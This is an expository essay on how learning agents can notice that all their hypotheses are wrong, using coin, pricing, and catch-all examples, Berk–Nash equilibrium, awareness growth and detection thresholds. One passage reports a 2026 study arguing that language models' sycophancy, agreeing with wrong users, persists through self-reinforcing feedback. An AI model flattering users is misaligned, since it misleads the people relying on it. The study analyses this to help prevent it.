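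The comparison detects an error only if a mixture of the agent's hypotheses predicts better than the best one alone. If the hypotheses are "20% heads" and "30% heads", no mixture can forecast more than 30% heads, so both methods end up forecasting 30% for a fair coin and the comparison shows no error. The comparison also assumes that observations are independent once the inputs are known. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, an agent that considers every bias would get a 50% forecast from both methods and miss the pattern.

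## Can an agent's own choices hide the error?

So far, the coin agent has seen every flip regardless of its beliefs, but many agents see only the results of their own choices. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1.20 on heads and loses $1 on tails, and the agent sees a flip only if it bets. It starts by giving heads a 55% probability, so it accepts. If the first flip lands tails, that probability drops to 41%, below the 45% it needs for the bet to look worthwhile. An agent that considers only the next flip will then stop betting and never see the coin again. If the coin is fair, the agent gives up an average of 10 cents a flip, and no test can help because it will never have data from more than one flip.

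### A price that fits perfectly

An agent that keeps acting and observing can get stuck too. For example, a seller might set a price p each week for a product that costs nothing to make. Average sales are really 12 − p. The seller believes they are a − p/2 and learns only a, so every hypothesis understates how strongly buyers react to the price. For a given a, the seller expects a profit of p × (a − p/2), which is highest when p equals a.

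If the seller starts at a price of 6, it sells 6 units, concludes that a is 6 + 3 = 9, and raises the price to 9. It then sells 3 units, which implies that a is 7.5. The average of the two estimates is 8.25, so that is the next price. The price soon settles near 8, where the seller's estimate of a is also 8:

| Price | Predicted sales | Actual sales | Expected profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
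| 6 | 5 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 20 |

At a price of 8, the seller predicts sales of 4 and gets them. Surprisal tests, predictive checks and bets would all miss the error, because the seller's favoured hypothesis assigns the true probabilities to sales at this price. A trial at 6 would expose the error, since the seller would predict 5 sales and see 6. The trial would also earn 4 more than a price of 8 does. But the seller expects it to earn 2 less, so it has no reason to try it.

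Random variation in sales keeps changing the price slightly, but the changes shrink as the seller's estimate becomes more precise. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 1, a million weeks would yield only about 2 bits of evidence against the seller's hypotheses.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists have a general definition for resting points like this one. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, adapt Berk's result that the posterior concentrates on the nearest hypothesis. When the data depend on what the agent does, so does the distance to each hypothesis. If the agent takes action x a share σ(x) of the time, the distance to a hypothesis h is

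K(σ, h) = Σ σ(x) × KL(P*(· | x) ‖ h(· | x))

where the sum runs over all actions, and P*(· | x) is the true distribution of results after action x. An agent's behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes has the highest expected payoff, given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to hypotheses with the smallest K(σ, h).

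A price of 8 meets both conditions. The hypothesis nearest to the sales at that price is a = 8, and if a = 8, the best price is 8. Actions the agent never takes have zero weight in the sum, so its predictions for them can be as wrong as its hypothesis set allows.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2022) show in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* which equilibria are most likely to attract an agent. If the equilibrium action is the only best choice under every nearest hypothesis, then for some starting beliefs the agent is almost certain to settle on that equilibrium. The price of 8 also meets this condition.

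But a Berk–Nash equilibrium doesn't always hide the error. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a seller can charge only 2 or 10, and average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller considers only straight demand lines within certain limits, and none of them fits both points. After many weeks at 10, the data make 2 look better, and after many weeks at 2, they make 10 look better. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 weeks out of 36, with predicted sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. In weeks at the high price, sales average 4.7 below the prediction, though the seller expects a standard deviation of only 1. Almost any predictive check would detect this error, even though updating doesn't.

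The error is completely hidden only in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's predictions are exactly right for every action it takes. The price of 8 is an example, and even a seller whose hypothesis set contains the true demand can get stuck there. Sales at that price can't distinguish 12 − p from 8 − p/2, because both give 4. If the seller considers every slope but its average belief about the slope is one half, 8 still looks like the best price. So a perfect fit at 8 doesn't show whether the hypothesis set contains the true demand.

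### Evidence that seems irrelevant

An agent can have the right data and still miss its error if it ignores them. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, study people who can see the results of every option, including those they didn't choose, but notice only what seems useful for their decisions.

In their main example, a patient who often takes a cold medicine wants to know if it is worth the money. The patient is unsure how often colds clear up quickly with the medicine, so they track the colds they treat. They feel sure they know the rate without it, so they don't track the colds they leave untreated. Suppose half of all colds clear up quickly either way, but the patient is certain that only 20% do so without medicine. They learn the 50% rate for treated colds and conclude that the medicine raises the chance of a quick recovery by 30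 percentage points. If a quick recovery is worth $10 to them and the medicine costs $2, they will keep buying a useless medicine for the rest of their life.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that for any wrong set of hypotheses, a person can filter the data in a way that seems harmless and never notice an event they thought impossible. Whether they discover the error depends on whether the data they track contradict their beliefs. People who draw needless distinctions tend to discover it because they are watching the relevant data, while those who overlook an important factor tend to stay wrong. Being less certain can also help. If the patient had started out unsure about untreated colds, they would have kept track of those too.

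The pricing example shows how easily an agent can lose the evidence that its hypotheses are wrong. Under the seller's hypotheses, a week's sales are useful only for the value of a they imply, which is sales plus half the price. Suppose the seller has records from equal numbers of weeks at prices of 6 and 10. The weeks at 6 imply that a is 9, and the weeks at 10 imply that it is 7. A seller who stores only the running average of these values has the number 8 and can't see the conflict. This average is a sufficient statistic if the hypotheses are right, so the seller seems to lose nothing by discarding everything else.

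Something similar may have happened at a real bagel business that the economist Steven Levitt studied. The owner set prices badly for years, which Levitt attributed to limited feedback. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that Levitt found the mistake in the same data the owner had. A mistaken belief about sales at the current price would soon conflict with the profits, but one about sales at another price would not.

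### Competition from rival hypotheses

An agent might still escape its error by comparing its hypotheses with someone else's. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) analyses an agent that uses one set of hypotheses to make decisions while keeping a rival set in mind. The agent switches to the rival set when the Bayes factor favouring that set exceeds a threshold, such as 20.

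Ba proves that, even with unlimited data, a wrong set of hypotheses can survive against any rival, including the truth, if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which the agent can get stuck. If it has no such equilibrium, some rival will replace it again and again, however high the threshold for switching. A small improvement on the original set is enough, so the agent doesn't need to think of anything radically new.

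Whether the agent switches also depends on its prior. Suppose the seller considers a limited list of values for a, gives a = 8 a prior probability of 10%, and has always charged 8. The likelihood of the whole set is an average over its members, weighted by the prior, so it is at least 10% of the likelihood under a = 8. At this price, the likelihood under a = 8 is the same as under the true demand, so the Bayes factor in favour of the truth can never exceed 10, and the seller never switches. With a prior of 1% on a = 8, the Bayes factor would approach 100 and the seller would switch. In general, for the error to persist, the prior probability of the equilibrium hypotheses has to be greater than 1 divided by the threshold. A simple wrong set can therefore be harder to displace than a correct one that spreads its prior over many possibilities.

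Ba uses this to explain why overconfidence might be more common than underconfidence. An artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and average revenue is (effort + talent) × demand. The artist's true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, but the artist is sure of a wrong value for talent and learns only about demand. Effort costs 0, 1.5 or 5, so the best effort is 1.

Suppose an artist's revenue is (effort + talent) × demand. Their talent is 1 and demand is 2, but they believe their talent is 2. They find revenue disappointing, blame low demand, and try less hard. Eventually they make no effort and believe that demand is 1. They then expect revenue of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, which matches their actual revenue of (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. Their profit is 2, when it could have been 2.5.

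An artist who believes their talent is 0 can't settle on a level of effort. With an effort of 1, they earn 4 and infer that demand is 4, which makes an effort of 2 look best. With an effort of 2, they earn 6 and infer that demand is 3, which makes an effort of 1 look best again. No single level of demand fits both results, so the evidence against their belief about their talent grows until they give it up.

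An earlier draft, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), has a similar example about investors. Extreme optimists trade in the stock market and learn that they are wrong, but extreme pessimists stay out, so they never do. In both examples, the error persists when it leads the agent to do less.

### Selection by results

In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2020) use a model of a large population to test whether agents with bad hypotheses lose out to more successful ones. Each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and sets of hypotheses that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Fudenberg and Lanzani then examine what happens when a few agents start to consider a wider set of hypotheses.

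They find that a self-confirming equilibrium can survive any such change. If every seller charges 8, the old hypotheses already fit the data perfectly, so a wider set can't fit the data better and gives no seller a clear reason to charge a different price.

A wider set of hypotheses may not spread even when it fits the data better, because selection rewards good decisions and a partial correction can make decisions worse. In their example, people choose how hard to work under a tax with two rates but believe there is only one. They choose an effort of 5, although 4 would be best. A few people then allow for a rate that rises smoothly with income. Their data come from people with an effort of 5, whose incomes are close to the point where the higher rate begins, so they overestimate how fast taxes rise at all incomes and cut their effort to 3. Average payoffs are about 2.50 for an effort of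 3, 2.80 for 4 and 2.60 for 5, so the people with the better-fitting hypotheses do worse than everyone else, and their hypotheses die out.

Fudenberg and Lanzani also suggest that errors last longer in closed groups of similar people. When people want different things, they make different choices, and everyone can learn from the results.

### Deliberate variation and its cost

An agent can create this variety itself by sometimes choosing an action it doesn't think is best. Suppose the seller switches at random between prices of 6 and 10. Its sales prediction is 1 too low at 6 and 1 too high at 10. These errors cancel in the overall average, so the seller has to compare the average error at each price. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages reaches three standard errors after about nine weeks. A test on total surprisal, which ignores the direction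 of the errors, would take about 18 weeks.

The seller expects these trials to lose 2 a week, but they lose 4 because profits average 28 instead of 32. Nine weeks therefore cost 36. Smaller price changes wouldn't reduce this total. Prices of 7 and 9 would lose only 1 a week, but the prediction errors would be half as large, so the test would need 36 weeks and again cost 36.

If the seller's hypotheses are right, the trials cost 2 a week and the seller learns nothing from them. The seller can reduce this cost by running trials less and less often, for example with a probability of 1/t in week t, which comes to about 14 trials in the first million weeks. The cost per week falls towards zero, but the number of trials grows without limit, so the seller would still eventually detect an error.

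A schedule like this has an advantage over experimenting only when something looks wrong, because it makes the agent experiment even when nothing does. Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* describes an agent that hedges against the true model being missing from its set, but worries less when its models explain past data well. At a price of 8 the fit is perfect, so such an agent would have no reason to worry.

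Varying its actions lets an agent detect the error, but updating its beliefs still won't correct it. Esponda and Pouzo note that an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong can keep experimenting forever and still hold wrong beliefs that depend on its own actions. A seller who alternates between prices of 6 and 10 still estimates that a is 8, and one who alternates between 4 and 8 estimates that it is 9. The seller can also detect errors only at the prices it tries, and some actions are too dangerous or too permanent to try.

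### An application to language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to large language models, treating a model's responses as its actions and the feedback it receives as its data. They argue, for example, that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, can persist when a system doesn't distinguish approval from accuracy, because its own behaviour generates feedback that reinforces the mistake.

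Their main tool, Berk–Nash rationalizability, also covers agents that never settle. It starts with every possible action and removes those that can't be justified by any belief that fits data from the remaining actions. It repeats this until there are no more actions to remove. For example, if the seller can charge anything from 0 to 12, its estimate of a must be between 6 and 12, so only prices in that range remain. The next rounds leave 6 to 9, then 7.5 to 9, and eventually only 8. The truly best price, 6, is removed in the third round.

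Xu and colleagues conclude that a system is safe only if every action that survives this process is safe. They say changing rewards or penalties may not achieve this, and they recommend changing what the system can believe. They also report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions.

The mathematics assumes a Bayesian learner that has a fixed set of hypotheses and eventually chooses the best action under its beliefs. It is not known whether language models learn this way. Behaviour that matches the theory is only indirect evidence, since a model could be sycophantic simply because its training rewarded agreement. The argument is more convincing as a warning about feedback. If a system's responses determine what feedback it gets, good results on that feedback don't show that its hypotheses are right.

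## Can an agent give a probability to "none of the above"?

An agent could also try to use Bayes' rule itself to detect that all its hypotheses are wrong, by adding the hypothesis that none of the others is true. Philosophers call this the catch-all. For example, the coin agent could give the catch-all a prior of 1% and split the other 99% equally between "30% heads" and "80% heads". If 100 flips fit both badly, updating should move probability to the catch-all.

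The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this idea in 1970 as a way for a Bayesian to keep an open mind. It also follows what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which is to assign probabilities of zero and one only to matters of logic. The original coin agent breaks that rule, because it is certain before the first flip that the coin isn't fair.

### The missing likelihood

To update the catch-all, the agent has to know how probable the data are if none of its stated hypotheses is true. If τ is the prior of the catch-all, x is that probability, and p(h) is the prior of each stated hypothesis h, then

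P(catch-all | data) = τx / [τx + Σ p(h) × P(data | h)]

where the sum runs over the stated hypotheses. For 50 heads in 100 flips, the sum is about 6.4 × 10⁻³⁵, so the catch-all ends up more probable than not if x is above 6.4 × 10⁻³³. But "neither 30% nor 80%" doesn't determine x. One of the unstated hypotheses predicts exactly these flips with certainty, and many others rule them out. So x could be anything from 0 to 1, and the posterior could be anything from 0 to almost 100%.

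According to Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Shimony himself advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior. John Earman worried that each new theory scientists "shave off" from the catch-all has to take its prior from whatever the earlier ones left. If the catch-all starts at 10% and every new theory takes half of the remainder, the tenth starts with about 0.01%. Earman also doubted that shaving off adequately describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically different from the old ones.

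### Giving the catch-all definite predictions

The simplest repair is to fill in x. Suppose the agent interprets its 1% catch-all as "some other bias, all equally likely". A particular sequence with 50 heads in 100 flips then has a probability of 9.8 × 10⁻³², as it did for the bettor who used Laplace's rule, and the posterior of the catch-all is

0.01 × 9.8 × 10⁻³² / (0.01 × 9.8 × 10⁻³² + 6.4 × 10⁻³⁵) ≈ 94%

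If the coin gives 30 heads instead, the catch-all's probability falls to 0.2%. So the repair detects the fair coin and gives no false alarm when "30% heads" is true.

But the agent has only added one more hypothesis, that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that a true catch-all is larger, because it must allow the agent to give up the assumption that flips are independent. If the coin repeats the earlier pattern of two tails and two heads, the agent comes to give the new hypothesis a probability of 94%, even though this third hypothesis is also wrong.

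The researcher Abram Demski has suggested another repair, a "Socratic hypothesis" that stands for "I don't know". It gives every possible outcome the same fixed number, and these numbers don't have to add up to one. For the coin, it might give 0.52 to both heads and tails, so either result has a surprisal of 0.94 bits. "30% heads" averages 0.88 bits a flip if it is true and 1.13 bits if the coin is fair. On average, the Socratic hypothesis therefore does worse than "30% heads" when "30% heads" is true and better when the coin is fair.

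This table gives the posterior of each kind of catch-all after 100 flips, starting from 1%:

| What the coin does | "Some other bias" | Socratic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 30 heads in random order | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Gives 50 heads in random order | 94% | 99.98% |
| Repeats two tails, two heads | 94% | 99.98% |
| Repeats three heads, seven tails | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Neither catch-all responds to the order of the flips. In the last row, the agent is at least 99.8% sure of "30% heads", although a simple rule predicts every flip.

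The Socratic hypothesis also amounts to a fixed limit on surprisal, which may suit one coin but not another. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, which is above the limit of 0.94. An agent with "50% heads" in its set would therefore abandon it on a fair coin, because the Socratic hypothesis would gain on it by a factor of 1.04 per flip, or about 2,550 over 200 flips. Lowering both numbers to 0.5 prevents this, but makes the Socratic hypothesis identical to "50% heads". The agent might do better by adjusting the numbers to how predictable its observations have generally been, but it would then need a way to tell an unpredictable world from one it has misunderstood.

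### Reserving probability for a new category

Some statistical models reserve probability for kinds of outcome that have never happened before. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, gives the example of an urn in which someone has found red and blue balls and expects the next ball to be red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4 and some new colour with probability 1/4. Nonparametric models, which don't fix the number of categories in advance, have rules for how this last probability should change. In one of the simplest, the probability of a new category after n observations is

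θ / (n + θ)

where θ is a number that the agent chooses. This gives definite predictions about how often new things should appear, so the agent can update on them.

A model like this can prepare the coin agent for a flip that lands on its edge. It won't help with the fair coin, which only lands heads or tails. If θ is 1, the probability of a new category falls from 9% after 10 flips to 1% after 100, so the agent becomes more confident that it has seen every possible outcome while its forecasts are still wrong.

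If the agent draws many coins from a bag, it can use the same rule to reserve probability for a new kind of coin. But to calculate how well a new kind would explain a run of flips, it has to assume some spread of possible biases. This is the "some other bias, all equally likely" hypothesis again, and it still fails on repeating patterns.

### Leaving the likelihood blank

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism, the prior and the likelihood of the catch-all both remain symbols without values. Every posterior then contains unknown quantities, but these cancel when the agent compares two of its stated hypotheses.

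They illustrate this with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for *Salmonella*. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. If she started with even odds, she should now consider a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one.

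Yet five positives are surprising even for a careless kitchen, so she thinks of a third explanation. The test strips may be contaminated and always give a positive result. This hypothesis gives her results a probability of 1, so with equal priors it is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen with working strips.

Wenmackers and Romeijn would usually have the inspector ignore the catch-all and treat all her probabilities as conditional on one of her stated hypotheses being true. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she takes its prior out of the catch-all and recalculates everything as if she had considered the hypothesis from the beginning. They say Earman's worry about running out of probability doesn't arise, because the catch-all has no definite prior. They accept that the inspector learns only what she should believe if one of her stated hypotheses is true.

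This method can't detect a misspecified set by itself, because the catch-all never has a posterior to compare with a threshold. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that people typically look for a new hypothesis when the evidence has a very low likelihood under every current one and more probable results seemed possible, but their model doesn't include that decision. If someone suggested "50% heads" to the coin agent, it could incorporate the suggestion, but it would still need a test to detect when it should look for a new hypothesis.

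### The risk of hypotheses that arrive late

An agent that accepts new hypotheses can also lose the guarantee that its forecasts will converge to the truth. If an ordinary Bayesian's finite set of hypotheses contains the truth, its forecasts are almost certain to converge to the true probabilities. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's agent has no such guarantee, even after the true hypothesis has been added to its list.

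Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent already has that hypothesis. New hypotheses keep arriving, and each predicts that the next flip will certainly be tails. If the agent gives each a posterior of 20% on arrival, its forecast for tails will keep jumping above 20%, when the true chance is 10%.

Small priors don't prevent this if new hypotheses are scored on old data. Someone who has already seen 100 flips can write down a hypothesis that gives exactly those flips a probability of 1. The true hypothesis gives a typical sequence a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the made-up hypothesis has a prior of 10⁻¹⁴ and the true one has all the rest, the made-up one still gets a posterior of about 57%.

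Sterkenburg and de Heide solve this by taking the priors of new hypotheses from a limited reserve and treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the agent did. A new hypothesis therefore starts with a posterior equal to its prior, and its posterior can rise only through its predictions of future data. This restores convergence once the true hypothesis is on the list, however many false ones are added later. Part of this protection comes from the shrinking of the reserve, which had worried Earman.

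The protection makes the agent slower. If the coin agent adds "50% heads" after 100 flips and gives it 1%, it will need about 53 more flips on average before the two leading hypotheses are equally probable, although the flips it has already seen favour "50% heads" by 6,100 to 1. The inspector's five positive tests wouldn't count in favour of contaminated strips. The protection seems too strict for her, since she has one simple alternative that nobody tailored to the exact results. It makes more sense for an agent whose program can generate thousands of hypotheses to fit whatever has just happened.

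### How the old probabilities should change

When an agent thinks of a new possibility, which economists and philosophers call awareness growth, it also has to decide how to adjust its existing beliefs. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed that the old possibilities should keep the same probabilities relative to each other. In the urn example, if a green ball appears, the agent splits its reserved quarter between green and the colours it still hasn't seen, and red remains twice as probable as blue. Schipper points out that the rule doesn't determine what probability green should get.

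Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, explain the rule's appeal with the example of someone going to a cinema without knowing what is on. This person thinks the film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and has considered only thrillers and comedies. Realizing that it might be a drama seems to give them no reason to change the odds between the languages.

But Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires this. A new possibility can change how the old ones relate to each other and to the evidence, and they see no general way to separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. For example, before the food inspector considered that her strips might be contaminated, she believed that a careless kitchen was 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. If the strips are contaminated, her tests contain no information about the kitchen,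 so she should return to nearly even odds. The ratio stays at 3.2 million only if "careless kitchen" and "careful kitchen" both meant a kitchen tested with working strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn's hypotheses automatically have this meaning, because they define each one by the probabilities it gives to the test results.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples from Anna Mahtani by dividing the process into two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities it is aware of, then extends its beliefs to the new set. The inspector would presumably have to settle what her old hypotheses meant before applying any rule about ratios. The division makes reverse Bayesianism easier to defend, but it moves much of the difficulty into the first stage.

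Schipper raises another objection, which applies to an agent that isn't sure of its prior. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in a prior that makes rain and no rain equally likely, and 10% confident in a second prior that makes rain twice as likely as no rain. It follows the economist Pietro Ortoleva's rule of acting on whichever prior it trusts most. The agent then becomes aware of something new, such as hail, and there are ten ways to extend the first prior but only one way to extend the second. If it divides the 90% equally among the ten extensions, each gets 9%, which is less than the second prior's 10%. The agent therefore switches to the second prior and suddenly treats rain as twice as likely as no rain.

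Each step follows reverse Bayesianism, yet the result seems to violate it. The switch depends on the agent choosing a single prior. If it averaged over all the priors instead, it would give rain the same probability as before, about 52%.

### A defence of the catch-all

Many philosophers take the missing likelihood to show that orthodox Bayesianism can't handle awareness growth. It needs a catch-all to make room for new ideas, but they see no principled way to give the catch-all a probability. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson replies that we can know something about a possibility without being able to describe it.

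The catch-all isn't always harder to judge than the other hypotheses. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry collections. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something else, even with no idea what that would be. The recipient may also understand what novels and poetry collections are and still not know which is more likely.

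de Canson also argues that the catch-all isn't something Bayesians add just to prepare for new ideas. Anyone who gives probabilities to "novel" and "poetry" must also give one to "neither", even if that probability is zero, because the laws of probability apply to every combination of the possibilities. Formally, "neither" is no different from "not raining", which we could equally well call "dry". On this view, when the person first hears of short stories, they divide "neither" into "short stories" and "something else still". This is the same kind of change as dividing poetry into verse and prose poems.

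This is a convincing defence of giving the catch-all a prior, but it is less helpful to an agent that has to update on a particular sequence of flips. Knowing the giver's taste helps because it makes some results more likely than others, and the coin agent knows nothing comparable about the biases or patterns it hasn't considered.

### What the history of science can contribute

An agent could base its prior on how often people's hypotheses have turned out to be incomplete. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1905 of scientific theories abandoned one after another, and de Canson notes that a physicist who knows this history could reasonably expect today's theories to fail too. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of when the same evidence supported another theory at least as well. Nobody had yet thought of these other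 theories, which he calls unconceived alternatives, but later scientists accepted them.

His main examples come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off particles that collect in the reproductive organs. He doesn't seem to have considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same line of hereditary material. August Weismann did, but he assumed that cells develop into skin or muscle because each receives only part of that material. Biologists now know that nearly every cell has all of it, and that different types of cell use different parts.

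Critics reply that science now has far more researchers and better methods, so a good alternative is less likely to go unnoticed. Stanford has answered that modern funding and peer review may also make scientists more reluctant to pursue unusual ideas. Critics also argue that new theories often keep much of what the old ones got right, so a theory can be replaced and still have been largely correct.

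Even if Stanford is right about his examples, it is hard to turn them into a probability. If we count three theories of heredity, all of which were missing an important alternative, Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance that the next theory is missing one too. If we also count ten discoveries that have lasted, such as the circulation of the blood, the chance falls to 27%.

An agent that faces many similar problems can use its own record to estimate the probability of the catch-all. Suppose it has studied 1,000 coins, and its hypotheses later turned out to be wrong for 50 of them. The hypotheses had failed a surprisal test for 30 of those 50 coins and for only one of the other 950. The agent still can't calculate the probability of a particular sequence under the catch-all, but it can estimate how often its hypotheses fail the test when the catch-all is true. If they fail for the next coin, the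 probability of the catch-all rises from 5% to about 97%. This estimate is only as good as the record, which counts the hypotheses as correct whenever nobody discovered that they were wrong.

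## When should an agent stop trusting its hypotheses, and what can it do then?

With enough data, an agent can find evidence against almost any hypothesis it holds. Suppose it believes a coin lands heads 30% of the time, but the true figure is 31%. The KL divergence is only 0.00034 bits per flip, so even a bettor who knows the true bias needs about 29,000 flips on average to build up evidence of 1,000 to 1 against "30% heads". An error this small may never affect a decision. The earlier bet, which wins $1.20 on heads and loses $1 on tails, is only worth taking if the probability of heads is above 45%, so the agent should refuse it whether the true figure is 30% or 31%.

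If the coin is fair, the same refusal costs the agent an average of 10 cents a flip. A test can reveal the error in both cases, but the agent has a reason to stop using its hypothesis for this bet only when the coin is fair.

### How much data it takes to notice

The statistician Joseph Berkson complained in 1938 that a standard test will reject a bell curve fitted to 200,000 real measurements of anything. He saw little point in running a test whose result everyone knows in advance. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann suggested in 1954 that statisticians should test whether the truth lies within some tolerable distance of the hypothesis, but they didn't explain in detail how to choose that distance.

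Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, assume that every model is false and ask how much data it would take to show this. Their model credibility index is the sample size at which a test, usually with a 5% false-alarm rate, would reject the model half the time, and it is infinite for a true model.

Lindsay and Liu's main example is the blood pressure of 1,239 women, which follows a bell curve closely except in the tails. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the bell curve with a p-value of 0.0016. When they drew many smaller samples from the same data, the test rejected the bell curve in 13% of the samples of 100 and in half of the samples of 315, so the index is 315. Two other common tests gave 220 and 240. Someone with only 100 measurements could therefore use the bell curve as a good description.

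Tests can also react to trivial errors. The heights of 2,603 women passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when recorded to the nearest millimetre, but failed decisively when Lindsay and Liu rounded them to whole centimetres.

For the hypothesis "30% heads", the index is about 20 flips if the coin is fair and about 8,100 if it lands heads 31% of the time. The second error is one twentieth the size of the first and takes about 400 times as many flips to notice.

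But the index doesn't measure harm, so an agent has to estimate separately how much harm an error would do. Suppose an agent believes that a safety valve sticks once in a million uses, when it really sticks once in 10,000. One failure would be enough to reject the belief at the 5% level, and the chance of seeing a failure reaches one half after about 6,900 uses. By this measure, the error is about as hard to notice as the difference between 30% and 31% heads, even though it makes an accident 100 times as likely as the agent thinks. And the seller who settled on a price of 8 could never notice an error that cost 4 a week.

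### The physicists' five sigma

The simplest rule is to reject a hypothesis whenever a test statistic exceeds a fixed threshold. Particle physicists use five standard deviations (five sigma), which corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces this convention to searches for new particles in the 1960s, in which physicists looked for unexpected bumps in graphs of their data.

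According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), the physicist Rosenfeld estimated that the field's graphs produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. If each one is a separate chance for a false alarm, a threshold of three sigma would give about 135 false alarms a year, four sigma about three a year, and five sigma one every 35 years.

*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) adds that physicists may underestimate the errors in their equipment and calculations. If the real uncertainty is twice what they think, a four-sigma result is only a two-sigma result. Another reason for caution is that many strong signals, such as the pentaquark's, have vanished with more data. Statisticians tease physicists about the convention because nobody knows any probability distribution accurately that far into its tails.

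How strongly a fixed threshold counts against a hypothesis also depends on the amount of data. Suppose an agent compares the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 30% of the time with a wider hypothesis that every bias is equally likely. A result of 44 heads in 100 flips is about three standard deviations above what the 30% hypothesis predicts, and it favours the wider hypothesis by about 10 to 1. A result of 301,375 heads in a million flips is also three standard deviations too high, but it favours the 30% hypothesis by about 10 to 1, because the share of heads, 30.14%, is much closer to 30% than to most of the biases that the wider hypothesis allows. This conflict between significance tests and Bayes factors is called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

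Physicists also disagree about using the same threshold for every claim. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) points out that the probability that a discovery is real depends on its prior plausibility as well as the data. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* argues that a single threshold ignores the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

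### Weighing false alarms against delay

An agent can instead choose its threshold by comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of continuing to use bad hypotheses. Suppose its hypotheses are wrong with probability π, a false alarm costs F, and each flip with wrong hypotheses costs c. The agent raises an alarm when the wealth of a bettor against its hypotheses reaches T. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1/T. If the hypotheses are wrong, the alarm takes about ln(T)/K flips, where K is the growth rate of the bettor's wealth in natural-log units. The expected cost is therefore at most about

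(1 − π) × F/T + π × c × ln(T)/K

which is lowest when

T = K × [(1 − π)/π] × (F/c)

For example, suppose 5% of the agent's past hypothesis sets turned out to be wrong, a false alarm costs $1,000, and using "30% heads" for a fair coin costs 10 cents a flip. For a bettor who assumes a fair coin, K is 0.087. The best threshold is then about 16,600, and the alarm takes about 111 flips to go off. If using the wrong hypothesis costs $10 a flip instead, the best threshold falls to 166 and the alarm takes about 59 flips. If it costs nothing, the best threshold is infinite, so the agent should never raise the alarm.

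The agent can't know how much harm an error would do if it hasn't thought of that error. But a rough guess is often good enough, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold. A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the wait by only about 26 flips. The guess matters much more when the error is hard to detect. For the 31% coin, the same factor of ten would change the wait by nearly 10,000 flips.

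### Ortoleva's rule for changing paradigms

Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) builds a threshold into a general theory of belief change. In his example, an investor has several economic models in mind but forecasts with the one she considers most probable. If the latest news had a probability above a threshold ε under that model, she updates with Bayes' rule. If the news had a probability of ε or less, as a financial crisis might, she goes back to her full list of models, updates the probability of each, and switches to the one that is now most probable.

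Ortoleva derives this rule from conditions on the investor's choices. He replaces the standard requirement that leads to Bayes' rule with a different one. If learning A would make her certain of B, learning B would make her certain of C, and learning C would make her certain of A, then she must have the same preferences after learning A as after learning C. His rule also covers news that had a probability of zero, for which Bayes' rule gives no answer.

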